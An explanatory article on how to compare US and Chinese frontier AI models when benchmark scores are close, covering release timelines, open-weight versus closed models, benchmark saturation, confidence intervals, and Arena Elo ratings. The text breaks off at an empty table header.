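# Comparing US and Chinese Frontier AI Models When Benchmark Scores Are Close

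## What is being compared?

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the AI models at the top of the public rankings. These are large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text to answer questions and write code, and that can now work through long tasks using software tools. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general models available at a given date. Since early 2025, the best American and the best Chinese frontier models have often scored within a few points of each other on well-known tests, but the people who run and interpret those tests disagree about how far apart the models are.

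Estimates of the gap between the best US and Chinese models differed widely in 2026. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) wrote in its yearly *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) that the gap "has effectively closed". On 1 May the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put the strongest Chinese model it had tested about eight months behind the American frontier. A week earlier, Chris McGuire, one of three fellows who contributed to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), had estimated the gap at roughly seven months and suspected that it was growing. In December the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) reported the same suspicion in *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026).

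Some of this conflict comes from how evaluators convert scores into months, and some comes from these writers comparing different things under different test conditions.

### The developers and their releases

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the US frontier as largely a contest among three companies: Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT; and Google, which makes Gemini. Meta (the Muse models) and SpaceXAI (Grok; many sources still call the company xAI) are close enough to matter.

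The Chinese field is more crowded. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a quantitative hedge fund. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. Moonshot AI makes Kimi, Alibaba makes Qwen, and MiniMax makes a series of models with names like M3 and M4. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, also makes models, including the video generator Seedance. Gul counts dozens more companies, including the food-delivery company Meituan. In early June 2026, only two labs had a model above 50 on the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis calculates from many benchmarks. By mid-July there were six, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), including two Chinese labs, Moonshot and Z.ai.

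Training a model produces a file of *weights*, or parameters, which are the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how the model responds. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model, study it and train it further. An *open-weight* model is one whose developer posts the file for anyone to download. The developer of a *closed* model keeps the file private, and customers can use the model only through the developer's service or a licensed host.

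A model can change from closed to open-weight after launch, and Chinese flagships often did in 2026. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3 on 16 July and scheduled the weights for 27 July, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, tried its successor as a paid service on 23 October, when Moonshot was promising the weights by 4 November. The weights were out by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). MiniMax launched M4 at the start of December and planned to publish its weights some weeks later, as Mo (2026) reported in *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？*. Artificial Analysis still listed M4 as closed on 5 December, according to IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026). NDTV reported that Alibaba announced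 Qwen3.8 Max with a similar plan.

The table gives the main releases since R1, the reasoning model with which DeepSeek (2025) announced performance "on par with OpenAI-o1".

| Date | Model | Developer | Country | Weights | Source for the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | R1 | DeepSeek | China | Open | DeepSeek |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | US | Closed | CAISI |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 | DeepSeek | China | Open | DeepSeek |
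| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | US | Closed | Council on Foreign Relations |
| 24 April 2026 | V4 (preview) | DeepSeek | China | Open | DeepSeek |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | US | Closed | Artificial Analysis |
| Mid-June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | China | Open | Artificial Analysis |
| 8 July 2026 | Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | US | Closed | Artificial Analysis |
| By 10 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | US | Closed | Artificial Analysis |
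| By 10 July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta | US | Closed | Artificial Analysis |
| 16 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot | China | Open, scheduled for 27 July | Axios |
| Second half of 2026 | Qwen3.8 Max | Alibaba | China | Open weights planned | NDTV |
| 23 October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | China | Open from early November | Willison |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | US | Closed | Artificial Analysis |
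| 18 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Neon | Google | US | Closed | Artificial Analysis |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | US | Closed | 虎嗅网 |
| 3 December 2026 | M4 | MiniMax | China | Closed at launch, open weights planned | 虎嗅网 |

Z.ai also released GLM-5.4 on 2 December, and Alibaba's Qwen4 Max was in the rankings by then. Developers often release models close together, so the date of a comparison matters a lot. Over eight days in July 2026, four developers launched flagship models, and Claude Fable 5's lead over the next-best model on the Intelligence Index fell from four points to one.

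### How a benchmark produces a score

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. GPQA Diamond, a typical question-and-answer benchmark, has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four answer options. The evaluator's program sends the model a question, lets it reason, then checks the letter of its final answer against the key. The score is the share of right answers, so guessing earns about 25% and each question is worth about half a percentage point. When CAISI ran the test in spring 2026, GPT-5.5 got 96%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 got 91%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the larger version of V4, got 90%, a difference of about two questions from Opus.

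SWE-Bench Verified works differently because its tasks are *agentic*, meaning the model has to take many actions with tools before submitting its work. Each of the 500 tasks starts from a real bug report or feature request in an open-source Python project. The evaluator gives the model the text of the request and access to the project as it stood before a human programmer dealt with that request. The model issues a command, such as one to view some files, a program runs it and returns the output, and the model uses the output to choose its next command, until it declares the work finished. The evaluator then runs tests that the model has not seen. The model gets credit only if its changes pass all the tests that failed before the human fix and break none that already passed. CAISI scored GPT-5.5 at 81%, Opus 4.6 at 79% and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 74%.

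The *harness* is the program that passes commands and outputs back and forth. It also sets the model's instructions, tools and limits, so an agentic score measures the model and harness together.

### How the settings move the score

Reasoning effort is the setting readers are most likely to see. Current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and users can choose how much reasoning the model does. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, offers low, medium and max. More reasoning tends to help on hard problems, so evaluators usually test flagships at or near the top setting. Artificial Analysis prints the setting beside the score: 54 for Grok 4.5 at "high", 51 for Muse Spark 1.1 at "xhigh", 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol at "max". Each developer chooses its own labels, so one company's "high" may not involve as much reasoning as another's.

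A token budget caps how much text a model can read and write during a task. Tokens are the units of that text, often fragments of words. CAISI allowed each model 500,000 tokens per task on SWE-Bench Verified, by a weighted count, and a million on two other agentic tests. A model that needs 600,000 tokens to fix a bug would fail under the first limit but succeed under the second. A tight budget therefore puts models that use more tokens at a disadvantage, even if they would eventually solve the same tasks.

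Evaluators have to choose between two kinds of fairness when they pick a harness. CAISI ran every model in the same simple harness, so that differences in score would come from the models. Artificial Analysis pairs models with coding products for its Coding Agent Index. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 80 in OpenAI's Codex, Claude Fable 5 scored 77 in Anthropic's Claude Code, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored 69 in Opencode, which is not a Meta product. These pairings are closer to what a programmer would use, but readers can't tell how much of the three-point gap between Sol and Fable comes from the model. A common harness also has a drawback, because a developer may have trained its model on its own tools, and the model may do worse with unfamiliar ones.

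The number of attempts can matter most. Suppose a model has probability *p* of solving a task on one try, and the evaluator gives credit if any of *k* independent tries succeeds. The chance of credit is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If *p* is 0.5, the same model has a 50% chance of credit with one try, 75% with two and about 94% with four. Real gains are smaller because a model tends to fail the same tasks repeatedly. At the extreme, a model that always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half gains nothing from more tries. Still, one model's best-of-four score can't be fairly compared with another's single-try score.

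CAISI's results give some idea of how much these settings matter in practice. Its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', which CAISI thinks is likely due to its instructions to the model, its harness and its token budget. On GPQA Diamond, which needs little harness, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own figure for V4 Pro. This is thin evidence, but it fits the expectation that settings affect agentic scores more than question-and-answer scores. CAISI's results table also has irregularities that the headline numbers don't show. DeepSeek's 32% on a set of hacking challenges is an estimate from a subset of the tasks, and on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, CAISI averages the results differently from the official method.

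Developers sometimes disclose their settings. When DeepSeek published agentic scores for an updated V4-Flash on 31 July 2026, its *Change Log* listed the effort setting (maximum), the two parameters that control randomness in the output, and the name of the harness. But DeepSeek had not yet released that harness, so at the time no outsider could repeat the runs exactly.

### Four different comparisons

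Even with identical settings, "the gap between American and Chinese models" can mean at least four things.

The US-China gap most commonly means the distance between each country's best model. CAISI's eight-month figure measures this gap by tracking the most capable publicly released American and Chinese models over time. This is the natural comparison for anyone worried about which country will first have a dangerous or valuable ability. But it depends on very few models, so one launch can change it overnight.

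A comparison of typical models can give a different result. In April 2026 McGuire judged that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Z.ai's GLM 5.1 performed about as well as DeepSeek V4 on most public benchmarks, so China had at least three developers at nearly the same level, all behind the American leaders. Gul emphasizes this breadth, arguing that no single failure would end China's ability to compete. A country can trail at the top and still have more companies just below it. The result also depends on which models are counted as typical, since an average over five flagships will not match an average over everything on the market.

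A hospital that is not allowed to send patient records to an outside company, or a firm that wants to retrain a model on its own data, may care only about the best open-weight model. Such a user would not consider a closed model like GPT-6.2 Astra, whatever its score.

Most customers, though, buy a service, which has a speed, a price and a limit on how many people it can handle. Moonshot sells a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro that runs two to three times faster, usually at twice the price. According to McGuire, DeepSeek admitted in April that it could not serve V4 Pro to most customers because it lacked the chips. The shortage did not affect CAISI's evaluation, because CAISI ran the model itself on rented cloud processors. Its scores therefore measure what the weights can do, not what DeepSeek's customers could get that month.

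### Open against closed, and China against the US

Writers often treat the contest between open-weight and closed models as the contest between the US and China because the two overlap. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, points out that most Chinese labs publish their weights. The leading American labs mostly do not, so the best open-weight model is usually Chinese and the best closed model is usually American.

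The exceptions are big enough to change the measured gap. The Next Web (2026) gives two figures from Stanford HAI's report: the best closed model led the best open-weight model by 3.3%, and the best American model led the best Chinese model by 2.7%. If both figures start from the same leading model on the same ranking, the best Chinese model must have been closed, since the best open-weight model was further behind. In early December 2026, MiniMax M4 tied with Kimi K3.1 Pro as the highest-scoring Chinese model on the Intelligence Index, but it counts only in the national comparison until MiniMax publishes the weights. American companies also release open-weight models, such as Thinking Machines' small Inkling 2 Mini, which came out in November.

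The gap between closed and open-weight models and the gap between US and Chinese models can also move in opposite directions. Stanford HAI's figures show the lead of closed over open-weight models growing from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3% in March 2026, but the same report shows the national gap effectively closing. A reader who took "open" to mean "Chinese" would wrongly conclude that China had fallen back over those nineteen months.

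## Why do close scores stop separating models?

Even when the right models are compared on the same day under the same settings, readers learn little if the models answer almost every question correctly. In CAISI's run of GPQA Diamond, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. DeepSeek looks tied with Claude and fairly close to GPT-5.5, but it made about two and a half times as many mistakes as GPT-5.5. Researchers call a benchmark *saturated* when the best models score so near its practical ceiling that it no longer separates them.

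### How a test runs out of room

GPQA Diamond was very hard when it came out in November 2023. Specialists wrote the 448 questions of the full GPQA set so that a web search would not reveal the answers. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, even after spending more than half an hour online per question, and specialists in the right field scored 65%. Diamond keeps the 198 questions that two independent experts got right and most non-experts got wrong. GPT-4 scored 39% on them at release, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026).

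As models improve, the leading ones all get more questions right. Questions that they all get right or all get wrong don't affect their order. In CAISI's run of 198 questions, GPT-5.5 missed about 8, Opus 18 and DeepSeek 20. If no two models missed the same question, all three got the same 152 right. If their mistakes overlapped as much as possible, all three got the same 178 right and the same 8 wrong. The order of these three models therefore depends on between 12 and 46 questions.

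Some of those questions are probably faulty. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of fault: a question with more than one valid reading, a wrong answer in the key, and a grading program that rejects a right answer because of its format. For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), expert validators reviewed GPQA Diamond, and the researchers set aside seven questions as unreliable because the validators disagreed with the question writers. A model that missed those seven and got the other 191 right would score 96.5%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the top score in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, at 96.3%.

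A model can score above this ceiling if it matches wrong answers in the key, either by luck or because it saw the key in training. The number of bad questions is also uncertain. The third-party site labindex quotes an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that about 8% of the questions, or around 16, may be invalid. GPT-6 Astra misses only about seven questions in total, so it would have to match the key on more than half of those 16. That is possible if many of them are just ambiguous and the key still gives the most likely answer.

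Statistics can flag suspicious questions, but it takes a specialist to tell which ones are bad. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) ranks questions by how strongly the pattern of models' answers suggests that the answer key is wrong, and it flags six of the 165 GPQA Diamond questions it covers. On these six, weaker models answered almost at random, while stronger models tended to agree on one option that the key marks as wrong. A wrong key would produce this pattern, but so would a very convincing wrong option, which GPQA questions are meant to include.

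### What 198 questions can tell apart

The 198 questions are a sample of the similar questions someone could have written, and a different 198 would have given somewhat different scores. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* questions right, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At 91% on 198 questions, this is 2.0 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 4 points, each way, from 87% to 95%. If we treat two models' scores as independent, the difference between them is more uncertain than either score. Opus and DeepSeek differ by 1 point, plus or minus 5.8.

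But the scores aren't independent, because both models took the same test. Only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong help to separate them. Suppose DeepSeek also missed six of the eight questions that GPT-5.5 missed. Then GPT-5.5 alone was right on 14 questions and DeepSeek alone was right on two. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as lopsided as 14 to 2 would happen about 0.4% of the time. Now suppose that Opus and DeepSeek missed 15 of the same questions. Their disagreements split 5 to 3, which is ordinary for eight coin tosses.

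| Comparison on GPQA Diamond | Difference in points | 95% interval, scores treated as independent | 95% interval, same questions, with the overlap supposed above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 minus DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.0 | −4.8 to 6.8 | −1.8 to 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 minus DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.1 | 1.0 to 11.1 | 2.2 to 9.9 |

Pairing helps a lot, but it can't make a two-question lead statistically significant. Even if Opus won the only two questions on which the models disagreed, chance alone would give both to one model or the other half the time. With one run each, the smallest lead that can pass the usual 5% threshold is six questions to none, or 3 points. Detecting a true one-point difference at this level would take at least 6,600 questions with independent samples, or about 1,550 if both models answered the same questions with the overlap supposed above.

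The six-point gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek does pass the threshold, and six points is a bigger difference near the ceiling than in the middle of the scale. GPT-5.5 scored 96%, which is odds of 24 to 1 for a right answer, and DeepSeek scored 90%, or 9 to 1, so the odds ratio is about 2.7. Scores of 56% and 50% give an odds ratio of only 1.3. A model would need 73% against its rival's 50% to reach 2.7.

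I would not lean on the exact ratio, though.

Because the models made so few mistakes, the odds ratio's 95% interval runs from about 1.1 to 6.2, and faulty answer keys can change the ratio substantially. If both models missed all seven unreliable questions, GPT-5.5 made one real mistake and DeepSeek made 13, which makes the odds ratio on the 191 sound questions about 14.

The top scores are now too close for any of these methods to separate. The testing company Vals AI has stopped running *GPQA Diamond* on new models because the benchmark is saturated. As of 1 September 2026, its ranking had Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 95.45%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 95.20% and Grok 4.6 at 94.70%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a February model, was ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, a summer flagship, by the equivalent of half a question. Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% with one effort setting and 96.1% with another, so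 a gap of about that size can appear between two runs of the same model.

### When a tie means parity

A tie on a saturated test doesn't show whether two models are equally good. Suppose one model's odds of solving any given problem are 2.7 times another's. If the weaker model scores 50% on a test, the stronger one scores 73%, which is an obvious gap. If the weaker model scores 98%, the stronger one scores about 99.2%, a lead of two or three questions out of 198. Two equally good models could easily finish that far apart by chance. Because a real gap and real equality would produce nearly the same scores, the scores are little evidence for either.

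If a test's questions are sound, two models that score above 90% can both do most of what it asks. Someone who only needs answers to similar questions may not care which one they use, but a tie on the test doesn't mean the models would perform equally well on harder work.

Close scores are good evidence of parity if both models still miss many of the questions, the test has enough questions to give a narrow confidence interval, and other such tests give similar results. Anyone claiming parity also needs to state a margin, such as three points, because no finite test can show that two models are exactly equal.

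### How common is saturation?

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for saturation in 60 text-based benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level the test seems to allow. If the scores bunch together well below that level, they call it *stagnation*, since a new kind of model may spread them out again.

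Akhtar and colleagues measured saturation with an index based on each benchmark's five best scores. They divided the gap between first and fifth place by the standard error of that gap to get a ratio *R*, then calculated exp(−*R*²). A result near 1 means the top five are practically tied, and one near 0 means they are well separated. Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks scored 0.7 or more, which they count as high saturation, and 14 of those scored at least 0.9.

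The finding that about half of benchmarks are saturated depends heavily on how the formula counts questions. To stop a few very large tests from dominating, it treats a test with *n* questions as if it had only √*n*, so GPQA Diamond's 198 questions count as 14. The top five GPQA Diamond scores in the study range from 82.9% to 87.7%, which gives a high saturation index of 0.88 with 14 effective questions but a low one of 0.16 with all 198. When Akhtar and colleagues switched to the full count, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, although the order of the benchmarks changed little. Their ranking therefore seems more trustworthy than their count of 29 saturated benchmarks.

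The index also covers only half of the definition, because it measures how tightly scores bunch but not how near they are to a ceiling. LiveBench, a test with regularly updated questions, had an index of 0.99 when its top models scored only about 79%, a case the study treats as stagnation.

A benchmark's age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The saturated share was 43% among benchmarks less than two years old and 55% among those more than five years old, though this trend was not statistically significant by itself. Larger tests were less saturated, but this is partly an artifact of the index, because its standard error shrinks as questions are added. Expert-curated tests were less saturated than others of similar age. Requiring written answers instead of multiple-choice ones made no measurable difference, and neither did varying the phrasing of the questions. Multilingual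 tests at first appeared less prone to saturation, mostly because they were newer.

Private tests did no better than public ones, and Akhtar and colleagues advise designers not to rely on secrecy alone. The advice is sensible, but the sample had only four private tests, too few to rule out a sizeable benefit from secrecy. Secrecy keeps the answers out of training data, but a secret test can still be too easy.

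### What the remedies cost

The obvious remedy is to write harder questions. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of unpublished mathematics problems, shows how difficult that is. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours to solve, and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Hard problems are also hard to check. An AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in May 2026, and the corrected version released in June addressed errors in 42%. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), scores then rose across the board, the order of the models stayed similar, and Claude Fable 5 reached 87% on the main tiers and 88% on the research-level tier. Faulty problems had therefore accounted for some of the apparent room for improvement.

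Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions across many subjects, has a similar problem. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of its answers, and with about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. If many of those disputed answers are wrong, the practical ceiling on scores is well below 100%.

Refreshing a test with new questions makes memorized answers less useful, but it doesn't leave top models more room to improve their scores unless the new questions are also harder. LiveCodeBench keeps adding problems from programming contests, yet it scored 0.77 on the saturation index. Someone also has to write or collect each new batch and check it, and evaluators have to rerun older models to compare them fairly with newer ones.

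When questions are private, outsiders can't check them. FrontierMath's faulty problems stayed in use until Epoch AI audited its own test. Outsiders also have to trust whoever holds the questions and whoever pays for them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* discloses that OpenAI, whose models are evaluated on the test, supports the project.

Longer tasks give models more chances to fail, but each task costs more to build and run, so the tests tend to have few tasks. Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of complex work in a computer terminal, has 66. For a model that solves half of them, the 95% confidence interval on its score is about plus or minus 12 points, three times as wide as Opus's on GPQA Diamond. The programs that grade long tasks can also be wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark,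 are broken.

In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Greg Burnham and Tom Adamczewski, who build benchmarks there, discuss why saturation is less alarming than it seems and how AI can speed up the making of new tests. One of Epoch's newer projects uses unsolved mathematics problems, which have no known answers to leak. But FrontierMath's corrections suggest that checking tests may remain slow even if writing them gets faster.

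Evaluators can also try to learn more from existing tests by studying how models reach their answers. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), from October, tested whether a model's correct solutions to easy problems can predict its performance on harder ones. The researchers simulated saturation with past results in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. They counted a question as saturated if the three best models of the previous half-year had all answered it correctly, and used the remaining, harder questions to estimate each newer model's true ability. The prediction methods had access only to the new model's transcripts (records of its reasoning, messages and tool use) from saturated questions it had solved, along with transcripts and ability estimates for the earlier models.

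The best method used a language model to compare transcripts two at a time. Across 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, its mean squared error was 0.26, against 1.37 for a baseline that ignored the transcripts and gave every new model the average ability of the previous half-year's models. That baseline was easy to beat because new models are usually better than that average. Still, the other methods, such as scoring one transcript at a time or measuring its length and style, did not beat it significantly overall. By subject, the paired comparisons had a significant advantage only in coding and cybersecurity.

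The method failed badly on mathematics in early 2025, when the first reasoning models in the study appeared. Judges that used late-2024 models for reference underestimated the five reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units on the ability scale, so an evaluator using the method then would have missed much of the period's biggest advance. The mean squared error was 6.20 for those five models and 0.24 for three non-reasoning models from the same period. Removing the reasoning text reduced the error for the five to 3.37, so the text accounted for only part of it.

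Comparing American and Chinese models this way is also complicated because evaluators can read everything that an open-weight Chinese model writes, but most leading American models are closed, and their developers usually don't reveal the full reasoning. Hiding the reasoning made the error three to four times as large in coding, cybersecurity and science. For coding, the researchers therefore hid every model's reasoning. They tried six closed models, all American, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the paired comparisons still beat the baseline on all six.

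## What does a lead of 2.7 percent mean?

The most quoted measurement of 2026 is Stanford HAI's report that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% in March. The figure compares two ratings from Arena, a website where people vote on which of two anonymous answers they prefer, rather than scores on a test with right and wrong answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a rating of 1,503, and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview had 1,464. The difference of 39 points has a clear meaning, unlike the 2.7% that comes from dividing it by 1,464.

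### From votes to ratings

Arena started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project by UC Berkeley researchers, and was later called LMArena. A visitor types any request, two unnamed models answer it side by side, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site had collected more than 3.5 million votes by September 2025, according to Contrary Research. By 22 November 2026, its text ranking alone was based on 9.2 million votes.

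Counting each model's share of wins would be unfair, because a model that mostly met weak opponents would look strong. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model instead. It gives each model a positive strength *s* and assumes that model A beats model B with probability *s*_A / (*s*_A + *s*_B). A program then finds the strengths that make the whole record of votes most probable. Two models that have never met can still be compared through opponents they share. (Some evaluators fit a similar kind of scale to test questions, with each question as the opponent.)

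Ratings are these strengths on a logarithmic scale: *R* = 400 × log₁₀(*s*) + *C*, where *C* is a constant that sets the general level of the numbers. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the Elo formula, familiar from chess:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

For Claude Opus 4.6 against Dola-Seed, the exponent is −39/400, or −0.0975. Ten to that power is about 0.80, so Claude's expected share of the votes is 1/1.80, or about 55.6%. If 100 people compared the two models and none declared a tie, about 56 would prefer Claude and 44 Dola-Seed. Someone who tried both on a dozen questions would have little chance of telling which was ahead. Distinguishing a 55.6% share from an even split at the usual 5% significance level would take about 300 direct votes.

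The constant *C* cancels out of the formula, because only the difference between ratings affects the prediction. The scale therefore has no true zero, and a percentage of a rating means nothing. If Arena added 1,000 to every rating, the predicted win rates would stay the same, but the American lead would shrink from 2.7% to 1.6%. If it subtracted 1,000, the lead would grow to 8.4%.

The percentage also depends on which rating you divide by. Stanford HAI gives the best closed model's 49-point lead over the best open-weight model as 3.3% in its highlights and 3.4% in its main text. Dividing by the higher rating gives 3.3%, and dividing by the lower one gives 3.4%. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) confusingly restates the 2.7% as "less than three percentage points" and compares it with benchmark gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 points from 2023.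 Those older gaps are in different units, so the comparison can't show how much the gap shrank.

### Had the gap closed?

In Stanford HAI's history of the gap, OpenAI's o1 had a rating of 1,405 in February 2025 and DeepSeek-R1 had 1,400. That difference gives o1 an expected win rate of 50.7%, which is practically a tie. By March 2026, the American lead had grown to 39 points.

Stanford HAI says the gap between closed and open-weight models has "reopened" and the gap between US and Chinese models has "effectively closed". These descriptions are hard to reconcile, because the leading model's expected win rate in March was similar in the two cases, at 57.0% and 55.6%. Both gaps were larger than at their narrowest but small compared with 2023, when the best closed model led the best open-weight one by 174 points, an expected win rate of 73%.

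Stanford HAI warns that confidence intervals overlap for many of the leading models and calls Arena "a complementary view rather than an absolute score". It doesn't claim that American models are 2.7% more capable or convert the gap into months. But in its overview, it also says that capability no longer clearly distinguishes the top models. Its section on the two countries relies on Arena ratings alone, which are weak support for such a broad claim.

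### What a vote records

A vote records which answer someone preferred on a request they chose. This is useful to a company building a chatbot. Visitors submit new requests every day, including open-ended ones that no answer key could cover.

But voters can only judge what they notice. An answer with an invented citation can win if it reads well, and so can a program with a hidden security flaw. *WebDev Arena*, by Vichare, Angelopoulos and colleagues, introduced Arena's web-development contests, in which two models each build a web application to a visitor's instructions. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* notes that voters still see faulty applications. A model will probably lose the vote if a button does nothing, but probably not if the code behind a working button is messy.

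Voters also respond to presentation. Stanford HAI took its ratings from the ranking with *style control* switched on. Style control adds features such as an answer's length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry model, estimates how much they sway votes, and removes that effect from the ratings. It can't correct for qualities it doesn't measure, such as a flattering tone.

Arena has since used the same technique to correct for other biases. In March 2026 it began turning a tenth of its one-model chats into contests between models partway through. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), voters in these contests favored the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if the earlier replies came from a model made by the same company. Arena added a correction for each bias in May, when it started counting these votes.

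Everyday requests, like saturated tests, may also be too easy to separate the best models. In the text ranking that Arena (2026) published on 22 November, Claude Fable 5.1 and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, both scored 1,502, one point below the much older Claude Opus 4.6. But in Arena's 4 December ranking, based on votes on web applications built with React, a common toolkit for interfaces, Fable 5.2 led Fable 5.1 by 94 points. The effort settings differed slightly in the second comparison, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. The new version seems to have been much better at building applications, and the difference didn't show up in chat votes.

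Most text votes also follow a short exchange, so they are weak evidence of how well a model does work that takes hours. In June 2026 Arena opened a separate ranking, Agent Arena, for tasks in which models use tools. It is based on signals such as whether people download the resulting files and how often they have to correct the model.

### The case against Arena

The most detailed criticism of Arena is that its rules favored a few large developers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed two million contests between January 2024 and April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 developers. It found that Arena let some developers privately test many unreleased versions of a model and publish only the result they liked. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

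The highest of many scores is likely to be partly luck. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, and each rating has a standard error of 5 points. The highest of the 27 ratings will be about 10 points too high on average, which is a quarter of the March gap between the US and China. New votes after release would remove this error, but the developer would still benefit from having found the version that voters liked best, which may not be the most capable one.

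Singh and colleagues also found that the closed developers received far more of Arena's data, because Arena showed their models more often and removed fewer of them. Google received an estimated 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. To test how much this data helps, the researchers trained a model on mixtures containing different amounts of it. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from Arena-style requests, rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture, a relative gain of 112% that the paper reports as its headline figure.

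The experiment shows that training a model on Arena's requests helps it with similar requests, a risk that *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) also raises. The experiment doesn't show that Google or OpenAI trained their models this way, or how many rating points they would have gained in live votes.

The third complaint is about removed models. Arena had quietly retired 205 of the 243 models but officially listed only 47 as retired, and 64% of those quietly removed were open-weight or fully open-source. Removals matter because Bradley-Terry ratings depend on shared opponents. If those opponents disappear while visitors' requests change, ratings from different periods become harder to compare.

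Many of the researchers work at Cohere, a Canadian developer whose models compete on Arena, and they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in few contests. They disclose this, and the counts of private versions and removals don't depend on their motives. The researchers recommended that Arena publish every score, limit each developer to around three private versions at a time, and apply removals equally to open and closed models.

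Arena had already promised to show models at consistent rates, in a policy it published in December 2024 after Cohere's researchers asked about the differences. Singh and colleagues kept seeing disparities. After a public dispute over whether the version of Llama 4 on Arena matched the one Meta had released, Arena announced on 8 April 2025 that it was updating its policies to support "fair, reproducible evaluations" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It now keeps a public record of new models and changes in method, and posts removals on GitHub, which provides some of the transparency the researchers wanted.

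If these practices still affected ratings in March 2026, they probably made the American lead look larger than it was. The four developers that Singh and colleagues single out for extensive private testing (Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon) are all American, and most Chinese labs publish open-weight models, which got less data and were removed more often. This inference is loose because the study's data end eleven months before Stanford HAI's figures, Anthropic isn't among the four companies, and Dola-Seed is a closed model.

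### Different work, different gaps

Kimi K3's results show how much a ranking can depend on what people are voting on. In July 2026, K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to take first place in Arena's votes on front-end coding (the parts of a website that users see). Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* presented this as evidence that China had nearly erased the American lead. Elsewhere K3 was near the top but not first. It ranked third on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. It ranked eleventh on Arena's overall text ranking, with 1,485 to Claude Fable 5's 1,508, according to 0dev's *Kimi K3 leads front-end development as Claude dominates Arena AI rankings*.

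The table converts several of Arena's gaps into expected win rates, using the Elo formula.

| Date | What people voted on | Best US model | Best Chinese model | Gap in points | Expected US win rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
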